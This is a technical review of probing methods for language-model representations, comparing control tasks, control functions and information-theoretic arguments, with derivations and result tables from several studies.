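The two sides also interpret the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten multilayer probes with one hidden layer to predict parts of speech, then inspected their mistakes. The multilayer probes were better at telling adjectives from nouns before another noun, as in "rental equipment". But they often tagged singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural proper nouns (NNPS in the Penn Treebank). The linear probes made this mistake less often. Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that the multilayer probe detects a sign of plurality and a sign of a proper noun separately and combines them into a category that the encoder did not assign to the word.

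Pimentel and colleagues think the errors are a reason to use a better probe. More complex probes make fewer mistakes overall, so in their view a researcher who uses a simpler one will misjudge the representation more often. On parts of speech, however, the difference is 0.1 points. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is also untested, since they did not check whether the larger probes combine the two signals. An experimenter could remove the plural signal from the vectors and see whether the NNPS errors disappear. Even then, the two sides would disagree about whether the vectors encode a category that the probe assembles from parts.

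### A probe that two tests rank in opposite order

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a case in which the control task and the untrained encoder lead to opposite conclusions about a probe. To avoid using an external classifier, they built a prompting probe. It gives GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, a sentence followed by the word in question, and takes the model's next-token prediction as the answer, with a new symbol for each tag. Training leaves GPT-2's weights frozen and adjusts only the vectors of a prefix, 200 artificial tokens at the start of the input that steer the model towards the task.

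They compared this method with a multilayer probe and a linear probe, using part-of-speech labels from OntoNotes, a large annotated corpus. They ran all three on pretrained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights, then repeated the experiment with the part-of-speech labels replaced by one random tag for each word type. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Probe | Real tags, pretrained | Real tags, random | Control tags, pretrained | Control tags, random |
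|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 13.14 | 74.48 | 7.66 |
| Multilayer | 94.01 | 47.89 | 69.58 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 38.84 | 48.75 | 35.76 |

On the random network, the prompting probe barely beat a classifier that always picks the most common tag, which scores 12.58%. Results were similar on the other four tasks, and on three of them (labelling names, semantic roles and coreference) the probe exactly matched always giving the most common answer. Li and colleagues took this as evidence that prompting learns very little by itself. By this test, it is the most selective of the three probes. But on the pretrained network it scored 74.48% on the control task, the highest of the three, so its selectivity is the lowest, at 19.80, compared with 24.43 for the multilayer probe and 40.81 for the linear probe.

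Li and colleagues explain the contradiction by rejecting an assumption they find behind control tasks, that the control score depends only on the probe. If it did, replacing the encoder should not change it, but all three scores fell when they switched to the random network. The score also depends on how easily a probe can extract the word's identity from the vectors. Hewitt and Liang had already used control tasks to compare the layers of ELMo, which would make no sense if the representation had no influence. The result therefore refutes a common description of their method more than the method itself.

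A prefix works by steering computations that the network already performs, and a random network performs no useful ones. Li and colleagues suggest that noise in the random network may prevent the prefix from learning. The prompting probe could have failed there because the prefix had nothing useful to steer, so its failure does not show that prompting memorizes little. Its score of 74.48% on the control task with the pretrained network is direct evidence that a prefix can store many arbitrary labels. That control task is therefore the more relevant test of how much the probe could have memorized when it scored 94.28% on the pretrained network.

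The multilayer probe's results on the random network are easier to interpret. It scored 47.89% with real tags and 45.71% with random ones, so real grammar helped it by only about two points. This supports the view that probes on untrained encoders rely mostly on memorizing words. But the low control scores conflict with Zhang and Bowman's finding that word identities are easier to read from untrained vectors. This could be because GPT-2 is a transformer, not an LSTM, or because Li and colleagues trained each probe for only one pass through the data.

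### Random labels for each example

Many recent papers cite Hewitt and Liang but assign random labels in a way that changes what the control measures. They shuffle the labels among individual examples, without regard to word type or any other feature that recurs. A large probe can memorize such labels for its training examples, but nothing it memorizes helps with new ones. On held-out data, the chance that the probe's answer is right is

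q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + q_K p_K,

where p_k is the share of label k in the test data and q_k is how often the probe predicts it. With three equally common labels, the result is one third whatever the probe does and however large it is.

*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trains probes on 13 language models that answer from retrieved documents. The probes classify the state of the available evidence into one of three classes. Their accuracy ranges from 0.69 to 0.91 with the real labels and from 0.326 to 0.341 with shuffled labels, where the average is 0.332. Subtracting the control score lowers every model's accuracy by about 0.33 and barely changes the ranking. The paper concludes that its probes depend on meaningful labels and do not just separate arbitrary classes. But any probe that scores above chance passes this test, including one that relies entirely on an irrelevant shortcut.

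A random-label control cannot reveal that vocabulary alone nearly solves a task, as *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) shows. Nabi trained probes on a small Qwen model to separate reasoning problems from factual questions. The best probe was right 99.75% of the time, and a probe with random labels 48.75%, about chance for two classes. Nabi cites the random-label result in answer to Hewitt and Liang's warning about memorization. But in a second baseline that Nabi also reports, a classifier given only the words that occurred in each prompt, and no vectors from the model, reached 96%.

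In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) used shuffled labels as a control for probes that predict how much of a task remains from the representations of a robot-control model. They report a large gap between real and shuffled labels even for high-capacity multilayer probes, and infer that progress is a meaningful property of the layer. If they measured performance on held-out data, the gap would stay large at any capacity, because no probe can predict shuffled labels for new examples. In a more informative test, they swapped the object in the robot's instruction, for instance from a pear to an apple, and a linear probe's estimate of progress hardly changed. The probe apparently relied on the camera images rather than the instruction, a shortcut that shuffled labels do not detect.

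Giving each question a fixed random label can reveal probe capacity only if vectors from the same question appear in both the training and the test data. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigns each question in a visual benchmark a random answer from A to D and treats accuracy above chance as a sign of probe capacity. If all the test questions are new, every probe scores about 25% on this control.

Shuffling labels per example is still useful for checking that no test data leaks into training and that the chance level is what the experimenter believes. It can also measure capacity if one looks at the training data. Hewitt and Liang contrast their method with work by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues (2017), who used completely random labels to show that neural networks can fit noise. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) draws random labels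 for each token, notes that this control stays at chance "by construction", and states that it does not measure probe capacity. The paper limits capacity separately by allowing only linear probes.

### Controls for other shortcuts

Word types worked for Hewitt and Liang because the same types recur in the training and test data, so a random rule about them carries over to new sentences, and because they are a plausible shortcut to the real labels. Outside word-level grammar, the shortcut may be different, and a useful control has to target that shortcut.

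Word-type controls are still used where they fit. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* applies them throughout the training of Pythia models and finds negative selectivity for two syntactic properties, the length of a dependency link and a word's depth in the tree. As with Hewitt and Liang's −0.7, the random labels are easier to read than the real ones because they depend on word identity, while the real ones depend on context. The control scores hardly change during training, so for many properties the selectivity curve is almost the same as the plain-score curve, shifted up or down. Using plain scores instead changed the paper's count of properties that follow its main timing pattern by only one out of twelve in each of two models. The control here affects claims about how much a model encodes far more than claims about when it learned to encode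 it.

An experimenter can also prevent the shortcut instead of measuring it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, uses no word or token type in both the probe's training data and its test data. Memorizing words then doesn't help the probe, and the paper argues that it needs no control task. This is correct for memorization, but the split does not exclude shortcuts that carry over to new words, such as guessing from a word's length how often a letter occurs in it.

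Other controls shuffle the real labels but preserve their relation to the suspected shortcut. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trains small networks to keep track of a changing state, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Each sequence has a label at every position, and the control swaps whole series of labels between sequences, so a control probe can learn only which labels are common at each position. Its accuracy stays at the level expected from position alone, between 0.17 and 0.50 depending on the task, while the real probes reach at least 0.93. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probes a small Pythia model for the categories of WordNet, a database of word meanings, and shuffles labels only among tokens that match in frequency, length, capitalization and several other surface features. If a real probe beats all the shuffled versions, these features alone are unlikely to explain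 its success.

### Position as the confound in chains of thought

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, adapt both kinds of control to the same shortcut. They study chains of thought, the intermediate steps a language model writes before it answers. For each token of a chain, they take the model's internal vector and insert it into a second run, in which the model has to answer immediately. They label the vector "recovering" if the model then answers correctly and "failed" if it doesn't. A linear probe has to predict the label from the vector.

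Earlier vectors in a chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting only a vector's position, not whether it contains a solution. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two control tasks to measure this. In the origin control, all vectors at the same position, say the 40th token, get the same random label. This is Hewitt and Liang's design with positions in place of word types, and a probe can solve it only by recovering the position. In the within-position control, they shuffle the real labels among different questions' vectors at the same position. This preserves each position's true success rate but randomizes which vectors are labeled as successes.

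The performance measure is AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random recovering vector above a random failed one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The figures are averages over 25 reasoning tasks, for one late layer of each model.

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Selectivity | Within-position control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.552 | 0.284 |
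| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.197 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

Both controls score above chance, unlike labels shuffled per example, so subtracting them removes more than chance performance. The within-position control measures how much the actual link between position and success could contribute. For LLaMA this is 0.052 above chance, compared with 0.336 for the real probe, so position explains little of the result. The origin control scores higher because its random labels can differ sharply from one position to the next, so a probe gains more from locating positions than it does with the real labels. Selectivity against the within-position control is positive for all 25 tasks in both models. The weakest case is Qwen on a causal judgement task, where the real probe reaches only 0.524 and selectivity is 0.042 against the within-position control and −0.021 against the origin control.

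The same two designs would give very different results for parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang's control is like the origin control, because it measures how well a probe can memorize arbitrary labels for words. The counterpart of the within-position control would measure how well a probe could do on the real task by knowing only the word. It would shuffle the real tags among the tokens of each word type, so that "blind" would be an adjective as often as before but in the wrong sentences. A probe that learned each word's usual tag would get about 90% on this control, judging by the 89.9% of Zhang and Bowman's tag list. If the linear probe managed this, its selectivity would be about 7 points instead of 26. A probe can therefore have high selectivity on Hewitt and Liang's control even if word identity accounts for most of its accuracy.

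A probe can also use shortcuts other than position in a chain of thought. Some questions probably have more recovering vectors than others at every position. Both controls break the link between a vector's label and its question, so a probe that had only learned to recognize easy questions would still show positive selectivity.

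## The argument for using the most accurate probe

Pimentel and colleagues would always use the probe that performs best, however large it is, while Hewitt and Liang would give up a little accuracy for a probe that memorizes less. Pimentel and colleagues start by defining what a representation encodes about a property as the mutual information between the two, which a probe is used to estimate.

### Why a better probe gives a tighter bound

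Take a token with vector r and correct tag t. Let p(t | r) be the true probability of the tag given the vector, and q(t | r) the probability that the probe gives it. The probe's loss on this token is −log₂ q(t | r), which splits into two terms:

−log₂ q(t | r) = −log₂ p(t | r) + log₂ [p(t | r) / q(t | r)].

Now average over all tokens. The left side becomes the probe's cross-entropy, H_q(T | R). On the right, the averages are the conditional entropy H(T | R) and the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. Since I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R), it follows that

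I(T; R) = H(T) − H_q(T | R) + KL ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R),

because the KL divergence is never negative. An experimenter can estimate H(T) and the cross-entropy from labelled data, but not the KL divergence.

Pimentel and colleagues estimated the entropy of English part-of-speech tags at 3.61 bits, and their best probe on BERT's vectors had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. The vectors therefore hold at least about 3.38 bits of information about the tag. A better probe would bring this bound closer to the actual value. The derivation does not involve the probe's size, so Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to limit that size.

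### Learning the task and finding the information

Pimentel and colleagues see a false dichotomy in Hewitt and Liang's question of whether the representation encodes linguistic structure or the probe has just learned the task. Learning the task means learning a good approximation of p(t | r), which also determines how much the vector reveals about the tag. A probe that has learned the task well has therefore measured that information. Labels alone cannot produce a low loss on new tokens. If every token had the same vector, a probe could learn only the overall frequency of each tag, even from a million labels, and its cross-entropy would never fall below H(T).

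The argument is valid if one accepts the definition, and Pimentel and colleagues present it as conditional on that. But it does not answer Hewitt and Liang's question of whether the encoder or the probe learned that a word such as "pizza" is a noun. The vector's mutual information with the tag is high in either case, because the vector only has to identify the word.

### Control functions and the gain

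For their own baseline, Pimentel and colleagues pass the representation through a control function c, which removes some of its information. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, guarantees that

I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R)).

Anyone who has R can compute c(R), so c(R) cannot reveal anything about the tag that R does not.

Their control functions remove the context. A function called id maps each vector to its word type, and a lookup table then maps the type to a fixed vector that is the same in every sentence. The gain is the information that this loses:

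G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R).

They also prove that the gain equals I(T; R | c(R)), the information that R adds about T for someone who already knows c(R). The two are equal because R determines c(R), so knowing both gives no more information about T than knowing R alone.

Suppose "blind" is an adjective half the time and a verb the other half, and the sentence always makes clear which. Knowing only the word type leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, and a contextual vector can remove all of it, so the gain for tokens of "blind" is 1 bit. If "pizza" is always a noun, its gain is zero. The gain for a whole corpus is an average over its tokens, so it must be small if few words are ambiguous, however good the encoder is.

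### Why the vectors hold as much information as the sentence

The most surprising step in the argument needs one assumption, that BERT never produces the same vector twice for different sentences or for different positions in a sentence. Let S be a sentence in which someone has marked the word to be tagged. BERT computes the word's vector R from S by a fixed procedure, so by the data-processing inequality R cannot hold more information about the tag than S does:

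I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

Because no two marked sentences share a vector, one could in principle write a list that gives the marked sentence for every vector. Looking up a vector in this list is also a fixed procedure, this time from R to S. The same inequality therefore applies in the other direction:

I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R).

Both can hold only if the two quantities are equal, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about parts of speech, or any other property of the text, as the text itself does.

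Pimentel and colleagues consider the assumption mild because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, and vectors drawn at random have zero probability of being identical. This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it. An encoder that outputs the same vector for every sentence also has uncountably many vectors available, and training does not draw vectors at random. Pimentel and colleagues also ignore the limited precision of numbers in a computer.

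*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, a decoder-only transformer gives different prompts different final vectors. This is the left-to-right architecture of GPT-2 and most current language models. For any two different prompts, the proof treats the distance between their final vectors as a function of the network's weights. This function is so smooth that it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a vanishingly small set of weights, and the paper constructs weights for which it is not zero. Random initialization therefore misses the small set with probability one, and the paper shows that a finite number of ordinary training steps cannot move the weights into it. The researchers also compared the final vectors of 100,000 real prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two alike in any of the models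 they tested.

The proof does not cover BERT, which reads in both directions. In left-to-right models, the result holds only for the last token's vector or for all the vectors together. For example, "love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "love your neighbour", but a left-to-right model gives it the same vector in both because it has not yet read the next word. That vector therefore holds less information about the word's part-of-speech tag than the whole sentence does.

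The equality complicates the comparisons that probing researchers usually make. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues applies to freshly initialized networks as well as trained ones, so both hold the same information about any property of the text. A network's different layers also hold the same information as each other, if the vectors for all the words are taken together. Zhang and Bowman's 20-point gap on parts of speech with 1% of the labels would correspond to a difference of zero bits of information, provided that their LSTMs also gave different sentences different representations.

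Pimentel and colleagues themselves conclude that a perfect probe would reveal something about the language and not about the representation. Its gain over a word-type baseline would be I(T; S) − I(T; W), where W is the word type. This difference is the information that the rest of the sentence adds about a word's tag, and neither term depends on the encoder. They call searching for syntax in contextual vectors "nonsensical" under their definition, since the answer is known in advance.

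Hewitt and Liang had started from nearly the same fact, but they took it as a reason to restrict the probe.

### Measurements in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues still ran the experiment, partly to test their way of estimating the gain. They used multilingual BERT, a single model trained on many languages, and treebanks from Universal Dependencies, which annotates many languages with the same scheme. When BERT split a word into pieces, they averaged the pieces' vectors.

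They compared BERT with two kinds of word vectors that ignore context. FastText vectors are trained on large amounts of text in each language and use the letter sequences within words. One-hot vectors only identify the word type, so a probe has to learn everything about each word from its labels. For every estimate, they trained 50 multilayer probes with randomly chosen depth, width and dropout, picked the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data, and measured its cross-entropy on test data.

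They also probed for dependency labels, which name the relation between a word and its parent. For instance, "love" is the subject in "love is blind" and the object in "greed can blind love". For this task, the probe received the vectors of both the word and its parent.

The table gives, in bits, the entropy of the part-of-speech tags and the uncertainty that remained with each kind of vector. The last two columns give BERT's estimated gain over fastText on both tasks, as a percentage of the labels' entropy.

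| Language | Tag entropy | BERT | fastText | One-hot | Gain, speech | Gain, dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.80 | −2.0% | 3.1% |
| Czech | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.5% | 4.1% |
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 4.4% | 12.2% |
| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.80 | −2.0% | 2.2% |
| Indonesian | 3.24 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 | −0.8% | 8.6% |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 8.8% | 8.7% |
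| Marathi | 3.17 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 1.49 | 4.4% | 6.5% |
| Tamil | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.57 | −3.5% | 1.6% |
| Telugu | 2.73 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.93 | −0.1% | 6.2% |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −4.2% | 1.2% |
| Urdu | 3.23 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 2.8% | 8.0% |

On parts of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and by at most 8.8%. On dependency labels it beat fastText in all eleven, but the largest gain was 12.2%, in English. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that most of the information needed to tag parts of speech is in the word itself, and that the task is a poor choice for studying the syntax in contextual vectors.

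The gains look small partly because they are given as percentages of total entropy. For English dependency labels, fastText left 1.00 bits of uncertainty and BERT left 0.45, a reduction of more than half. Accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. Pimentel and colleagues describe the result as 12% more information than fastText, but 12.2% is a share of the total entropy of 4.48 bits. BERT's estimate is about 16% higher than the fastText estimate of 3.48 bits.

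Some of the smaller differences may also be noise. The Marathi part-of-speech test set has 412 words, and none of the estimates have error margins.

### Why an estimated gain can be negative

A true gain cannot be negative, because BERT's vectors determine the word type and so contain everything the baseline contains. But the experimenter subtracts one probe's cross-entropy from another's, and each includes its own probe's error:

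estimated gain = true gain + error of the baseline probe − error of the BERT probe.

The errors are KL divergences. If the BERT probe's error exceeds the baseline probe's by more than the true gain, the estimate is negative.

In Turkish, the fastText probe had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. Apart from sampling error, knowing the word therefore leaves at most 0.23 bits of uncertainty about its tag, and knowing BERT's vector cannot leave more. The best of 50 probes on BERT's vectors had a cross-entropy of 0.36 bits, so at least 0.13 bits, more than a third, must be the probe's own error. If the baseline probe has a larger error than the BERT probe, the estimated gain will be too large, but it won't be negative, so the experimenter can't detect the error from its sign.

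Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative gains to finite training data, which prevents a probe from fully learning to recover the word from its vector. Treebank size is not the whole explanation, since Marathi has the smallest training set, about 3,000 words, and a positive gain, while Finnish has over 160,000 words and a negative one. The word vectors may also contribute, because Basque, Finnish, Tamil, Telugu and Turkish express much of their grammar through suffixes. fastText can detect suffixes in a word's letters, but averaging BERT's word pieces may blur them. However, Korean also relies heavily on suffixes, and BERT had its largest gain on parts of speech in that language.

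The two baselines provide stronger evidence that these numbers are not close to the true mutual information. FastText and one-hot vectors both depend only on the word type, so they hold exactly the same information about the tag as long as each type has its own vector. Yet in Tamil the remaining uncertainty was 0.47 bits with fastText and 1.57 bits with one-hot vectors. This 1.10-bit difference is ten times the difference between BERT and fastText, and it must come entirely from the probes. A probe on one-hot vectors can only guess the tag of a word that was not in its training data, while the fastText vector for such a word resembles those of similar words that were. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) later made the same point about fastText and random word vectors.

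For Turkish, a better probe for BERT's vectors would recover the word, look up its fastText vector and apply the fastText probe, for a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. A probe that recovered the whole sentence and ran the best available Turkish tagger on it would do better still. If we followed the advice to use the best probe, the result would therefore depend on the tagger, and BERT's vectors would only store the text.

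Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from a left-to-right model's vectors, one token at a time. It runs candidate tokens through the network and keeps the one whose vector matches. On GPT-2 it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, taking about 28 seconds each on average. It needs the network's weights and the vectors at every position, which an ordinary probe doesn't have. But attaching a tagger to it would produce a probe exactly as accurate as the tagger, and in theory this would also work on an untrained network.

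### The reply from encrypted documents

Hewitt and colleagues accept that a sentence and its BERT vectors have the same mutual information with the sentence's grammar, but they argue that the goal of probing is not to estimate mutual information. They compare an encrypted document with its plain text. Both have the same mutual information with the document's topic, because mutual information allows unlimited computation, which is enough to break the encryption without the key. But the plain text is more useful to someone who wants to know the topic, because it is already decrypted. In the same way, BERT can be useful by making a sentence's grammar easier to extract.

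Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give an earlier version of the example in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They imagine intercepting an opponent's messages, encrypted with RSA, a cipher whose encryption key is public. With unlimited time, a reader could encrypt every possible message with that key until a result matched the intercepted text. The encrypted text therefore holds the same information about the message as the plain text, though no realistic reader could extract it. They define a measure that counts only what a stated set of functions can extract, which Hewitt and colleagues adopt in their method. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) adds a milder case. Translating a text into a language with very complex grammar would also make its label harder to predict without changing the mutual information.

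The problem is wider than probing. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) discuss AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. Because the rules and the learning algorithm are short, classical information theory seems to imply that the program learned next to nothing. They attribute such paradoxes partly to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power.

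The reply does not find a mistake in the proof, and Pimentel and colleagues had anticipated much of the reply. They acknowledge that Hewitt and Liang's work can be read as claiming that BERT makes a sentence's syntax easier to extract. They object that nobody had properly defined ease of extraction, although they name the measure by Xu and colleagues as a possible exception. The number of layers in a probe is not an adequate measure, because a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is wide enough. They recommend that future work focus on ease of extraction rather than on information or the size of the probe. Pimentel and Cotterell later called the equal-information result unintuitive and proposed a measure for limited data.

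So both sides accept that mutual information does not distinguish a good encoder from a bad one. The encryption example is convincing because it shows that this is a defect for most researchers, who want to learn what an encoder did to its input. The example does not supply the missing definition, and any definition has to specify a reader with limited abilities, even though Pimentel and colleagues had hoped to avoid artificial limits on the probe.

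### What lower loss can and cannot show

Part of the argument still holds despite the reply. H(T) and H(T | R) are the same for any two probes of the same representation, so the probes' cross-entropies differ only because their errors differ. The probe with the lower cross-entropy therefore gives the better estimate of the mutual information, assuming that the experimenter chose the probe on validation data and has a large enough test set.

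The measure also has to be cross-entropy rather than accuracy, although the two usually agree. When Pimentel and colleagues probed for Telugu dependency labels, fixed random word vectors gave higher accuracy than one-hot vectors (69% against 67%) but higher cross-entropy (1.96 bits against 1.85). A probe that is right more often can still have higher cross-entropy if it is too confident when it is wrong.

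The strongest probe is the right choice when the question is whether anyone could recover particular information from the vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a company that stores a model's internal vectors is in effect storing its users' text. If a weak probe failed to recover that text, this would not show that the text was safe, since an attacker would not use only a linear classifier.

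It does not follow that a researcher can rank representations by how well the best probe does on each. Knowing that one representation holds at least 3.4 bits and another at least 3.2 does not reveal which holds more. As *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) recounts, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) split a probe's cross-entropy into the entropy of the labels, the mutual information and the probe's error. If encoders A and B both keep all sentences apart, their entropy and mutual information terms are equal and cancel out:

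H_q(T | R_A) − H_q(T | R_B) = KL_A − KL_B.

The whole difference is probe error, which Pimentel and colleagues want to minimize, and it would disappear with perfect probes. With real probes, it indicates which representation suits that probe family and that amount of labelled data. This is useful to know, but the researcher then has to justify the choice of family and data, and can no longer do so by saying that the probe is the best available.

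Recent papers still conflate the two ideas. *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (2025) describes training a probe as estimating mutual information, but also uses the probe's performance to quantify how well a model's representations encode a linguistic property. An accurate estimate of mutual information would be the same for every model that maps different inputs to different representations, so the probe's performance must measure something else. Barez and colleagues avoid this confusion by using a linear probe to test whether a property is linearly accessible and a multilayer probe to test whether a more expressive function can retrieve it.

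The same difficulty arises in causal abstraction, a method that tests whether a network implements a particular algorithm. Researchers map the network's internal vectors to the algorithm's variables, change the vectors, and check whether the resulting output matches the algorithm's prediction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that with sufficiently complex maps, the match was nearly perfect even for networks that could not do the task. With linear maps, the match improved during training roughly as the network's performance did, but was still only approximate in the fully trained network.

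## Whether the control task and the control function are the same test

Pimentel and colleagues proposed control functions as a replacement for control tasks. Later the same year, *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) defended Hewitt and Liang's distinction between what a representation contains and what a probe learns, but claimed that the two controls are equivalent, so that the choice between them hardly matters. Belinkov's survey repeats this claim, calling the criteria "almost equivalent, both theoretically and empirically". However, Zhu and Rudzicz's proof needs an assumption that is false for Hewitt and Liang's control task, and the correlations they report are low.

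### Three terms in the loss

Zhu and Rudzicz rearrange Pimentel and colleagues' derivation. A probe's cross-entropy is H(T | R) plus the probe's error, and H(T | R) equals H(T) − I(T; R), so

H_q(T | R) = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL.

The entropy of the tags, H(T), is the same for every representation and probe, so a low loss can come from a representation with a lot of information about the tag or from a probe with a small error. Zhu and Rudzicz match these to Hewitt and Liang's two explanations, that the representation encodes the structure or that the probe has learned the task.

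A probe's loss alone isn't enough to tell which of two representations holds more information about the tags. Suppose the tags have an entropy of 2 bits. One encoder's vectors hold 1.7 bits of information about them, and the probe's error is 0.2 bits, so the loss is 2 − 1.7 + 0.2 = 0.5 bits. Another encoder's vectors hold only 1.5 bits, but the probe on them has no error, so the loss is also 2 − 1.5 + 0 = 0.5 bits.

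The ambiguity is limited, though, because a loss of 0.5 bits still guarantees at least 1.5 bits of information. A low loss therefore requires both an informative representation and a probe that has learned to extract that information. Pimentel and colleagues note that their claim of a false dichotomy assumes Hewitt and Liang meant an exclusive "or". Zhu and Rudzicz defend the non-exclusive version, so they barely disagree with Pimentel and colleagues on this point.

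The three terms also fail to distinguish the cases that worried Hewitt and Liang. If every word had only one possible tag, a large probe with enough labels could reach zero error both on vectors that group the nouns together and on vectors that only identify each word. The KL term measures how well the trained probe matches the true probabilities, but not how much it had to learn to do so.

### Comparing representations and comparing probes

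The ambiguity matters only when someone compares representations. Losses for probes on the same representation differ only because the probes' errors differ. For example, if two probes on the first encoder's vectors have losses of 0.5 and 0.4 bits, their errors must be 0.2 and 0.1 bits.

Zhu and Rudzicz agree that a good probe minimizes the KL divergence but call cross-entropy insufficient for choosing one. That conclusion does not follow when the representation is fixed, as it is in their main experiment, which compares probes on multilingual BERT.

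The ambiguity does arise in practice when comparing representations. In Pimentel and colleagues' Turkish experiment, the probe on BERT's vectors had a higher loss than the one on fastText's, despite BERT's extra context. *Statistical Deficiency for Task Inclusion Estimation* (2025) applies a similar decomposition to the training of whole models and to probing. It agrees with Pimentel and colleagues that the usual interpretation of probing would be correct with a sufficiently powerful probe. In the example above, a perfect probe would lower the first encoder's loss to 0.3 bits and leave the second's at 0.5, revealing the difference between them. But if both encoders kept all sentences apart, a perfect probe would reach the same loss on each.

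### The argument for equivalence

Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as a difference in accuracy. Zhu and Rudzicz measure it in cross-entropy instead, so that they can compare it with the gain. Let C be the random label that the control task gives to a token. Applying the decomposition to both tasks and subtracting gives

H_q(C | R) − H_q(T | R) = [H(C) − H(T)] + I(T; R) − I(C; R) + KL_C − KL_T,

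where KL_C and KL_T are the errors of the control probe and the real probe. The two entropies are constants. Zhu and Rudzicz then assume that the control label is independent of the representation, which makes I(C; R) zero. Selectivity then equals I(T; R), apart from a constant and the difference between two probe errors.

The estimated gain also differs from the true gain by a difference between two probe errors. In an appendix, Zhu and Rudzicz compare the two differences. The error on the real task cancels out because it appears in both. They argue that if the randomization is perfect, the errors of the two control probes depend only on how common each label is, not on the representation. They conclude that the criteria are equivalent apart from irrelevant terms.

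However, two estimates can have the same error and still be of different quantities. By this argument, selectivity would estimate I(T; R), while the gain is I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)). These are equal only if the control function removes all information about the tag. Pimentel and colleagues' control functions keep the word type, which carries most of that information. By their estimates for English parts of speech, selectivity would be about 3.4 bits and the gain about 0.16 bits for the same vectors.

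### Why the control labels depend on the vectors

In Hewitt and Liang's control task, the word type determines the label, so any vector that identifies the word also determines the label. Pimentel and colleagues already assume, for their control function, that every vector identifies its word. Under that assumption, knowing the vector leaves no uncertainty about the control label, so I(C; R) equals H(C), its largest possible value. The proof requires I(C; R) to be zero.

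The experimenter trains and tests the probe on a single draw of the labels, in which "pizza" has the same label everywhere. The assumption may seem plausible because it is true before the draw, when knowing that a word is "pizza" doesn't help predict its label.

With the correct value of I(C; R), the equation becomes

H_q(C | R) − H_q(T | R) = KL_C − KL_T − H(T | R).

If both probes were perfect, selectivity in bits would be −H(T | R), which is never positive, so it is not an estimate of mutual information. It is high only if the probe does well on the real task and has a large error on the control task, which is what Hewitt and Liang wanted from a selective probe.

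Measured accuracies also contradict the assumption that control labels are independent of the vectors. If they were independent, a probe could do no better than always guessing the most common label. In Li and colleagues' experiment, that guess was right for 6.58% of control labels, but even the linear probe scored 48.75% on pretrained GPT-2.

Other controls satisfy the assumption or come close. In *Refit the Probe*, where the control labels depend only on position, average control accuracies on the odd-or-even task stayed between 0.498 and 0.502. Subtracting them lowers every score by nearly the same amount, so the ranking of layers stays almost unchanged.

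*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* uses word-type labels because they depend on the model. It measures how sensitive the language model's training loss is to the directions a probe uses. It then subtracts the same measure for a control probe, since the result may reflect the model's "changing ability to memorize such associations". Labels independent of the vectors could not correct for that change.

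### One random label per word type or per token

The independence assumption would hold if every token got its own random label, but such a control could no longer detect memorization. The table shows an invented example with two probes on the same vectors. The real tags and the control labels each have an entropy of 2 bits, and neither probe overfits. Selectivity here is the control loss minus the real loss, in bits.

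| Probe | Real loss | Control loss, label per type | Selectivity | Control loss, label per token | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Large | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Selectivity is higher for the small probe when each word type has one label, because the large probe easily memorizes the labels. If labels are instead assigned per token, neither probe can predict them, so selectivity is 2 bits minus the loss on the real task and is higher for the large probe, which has the lower loss.

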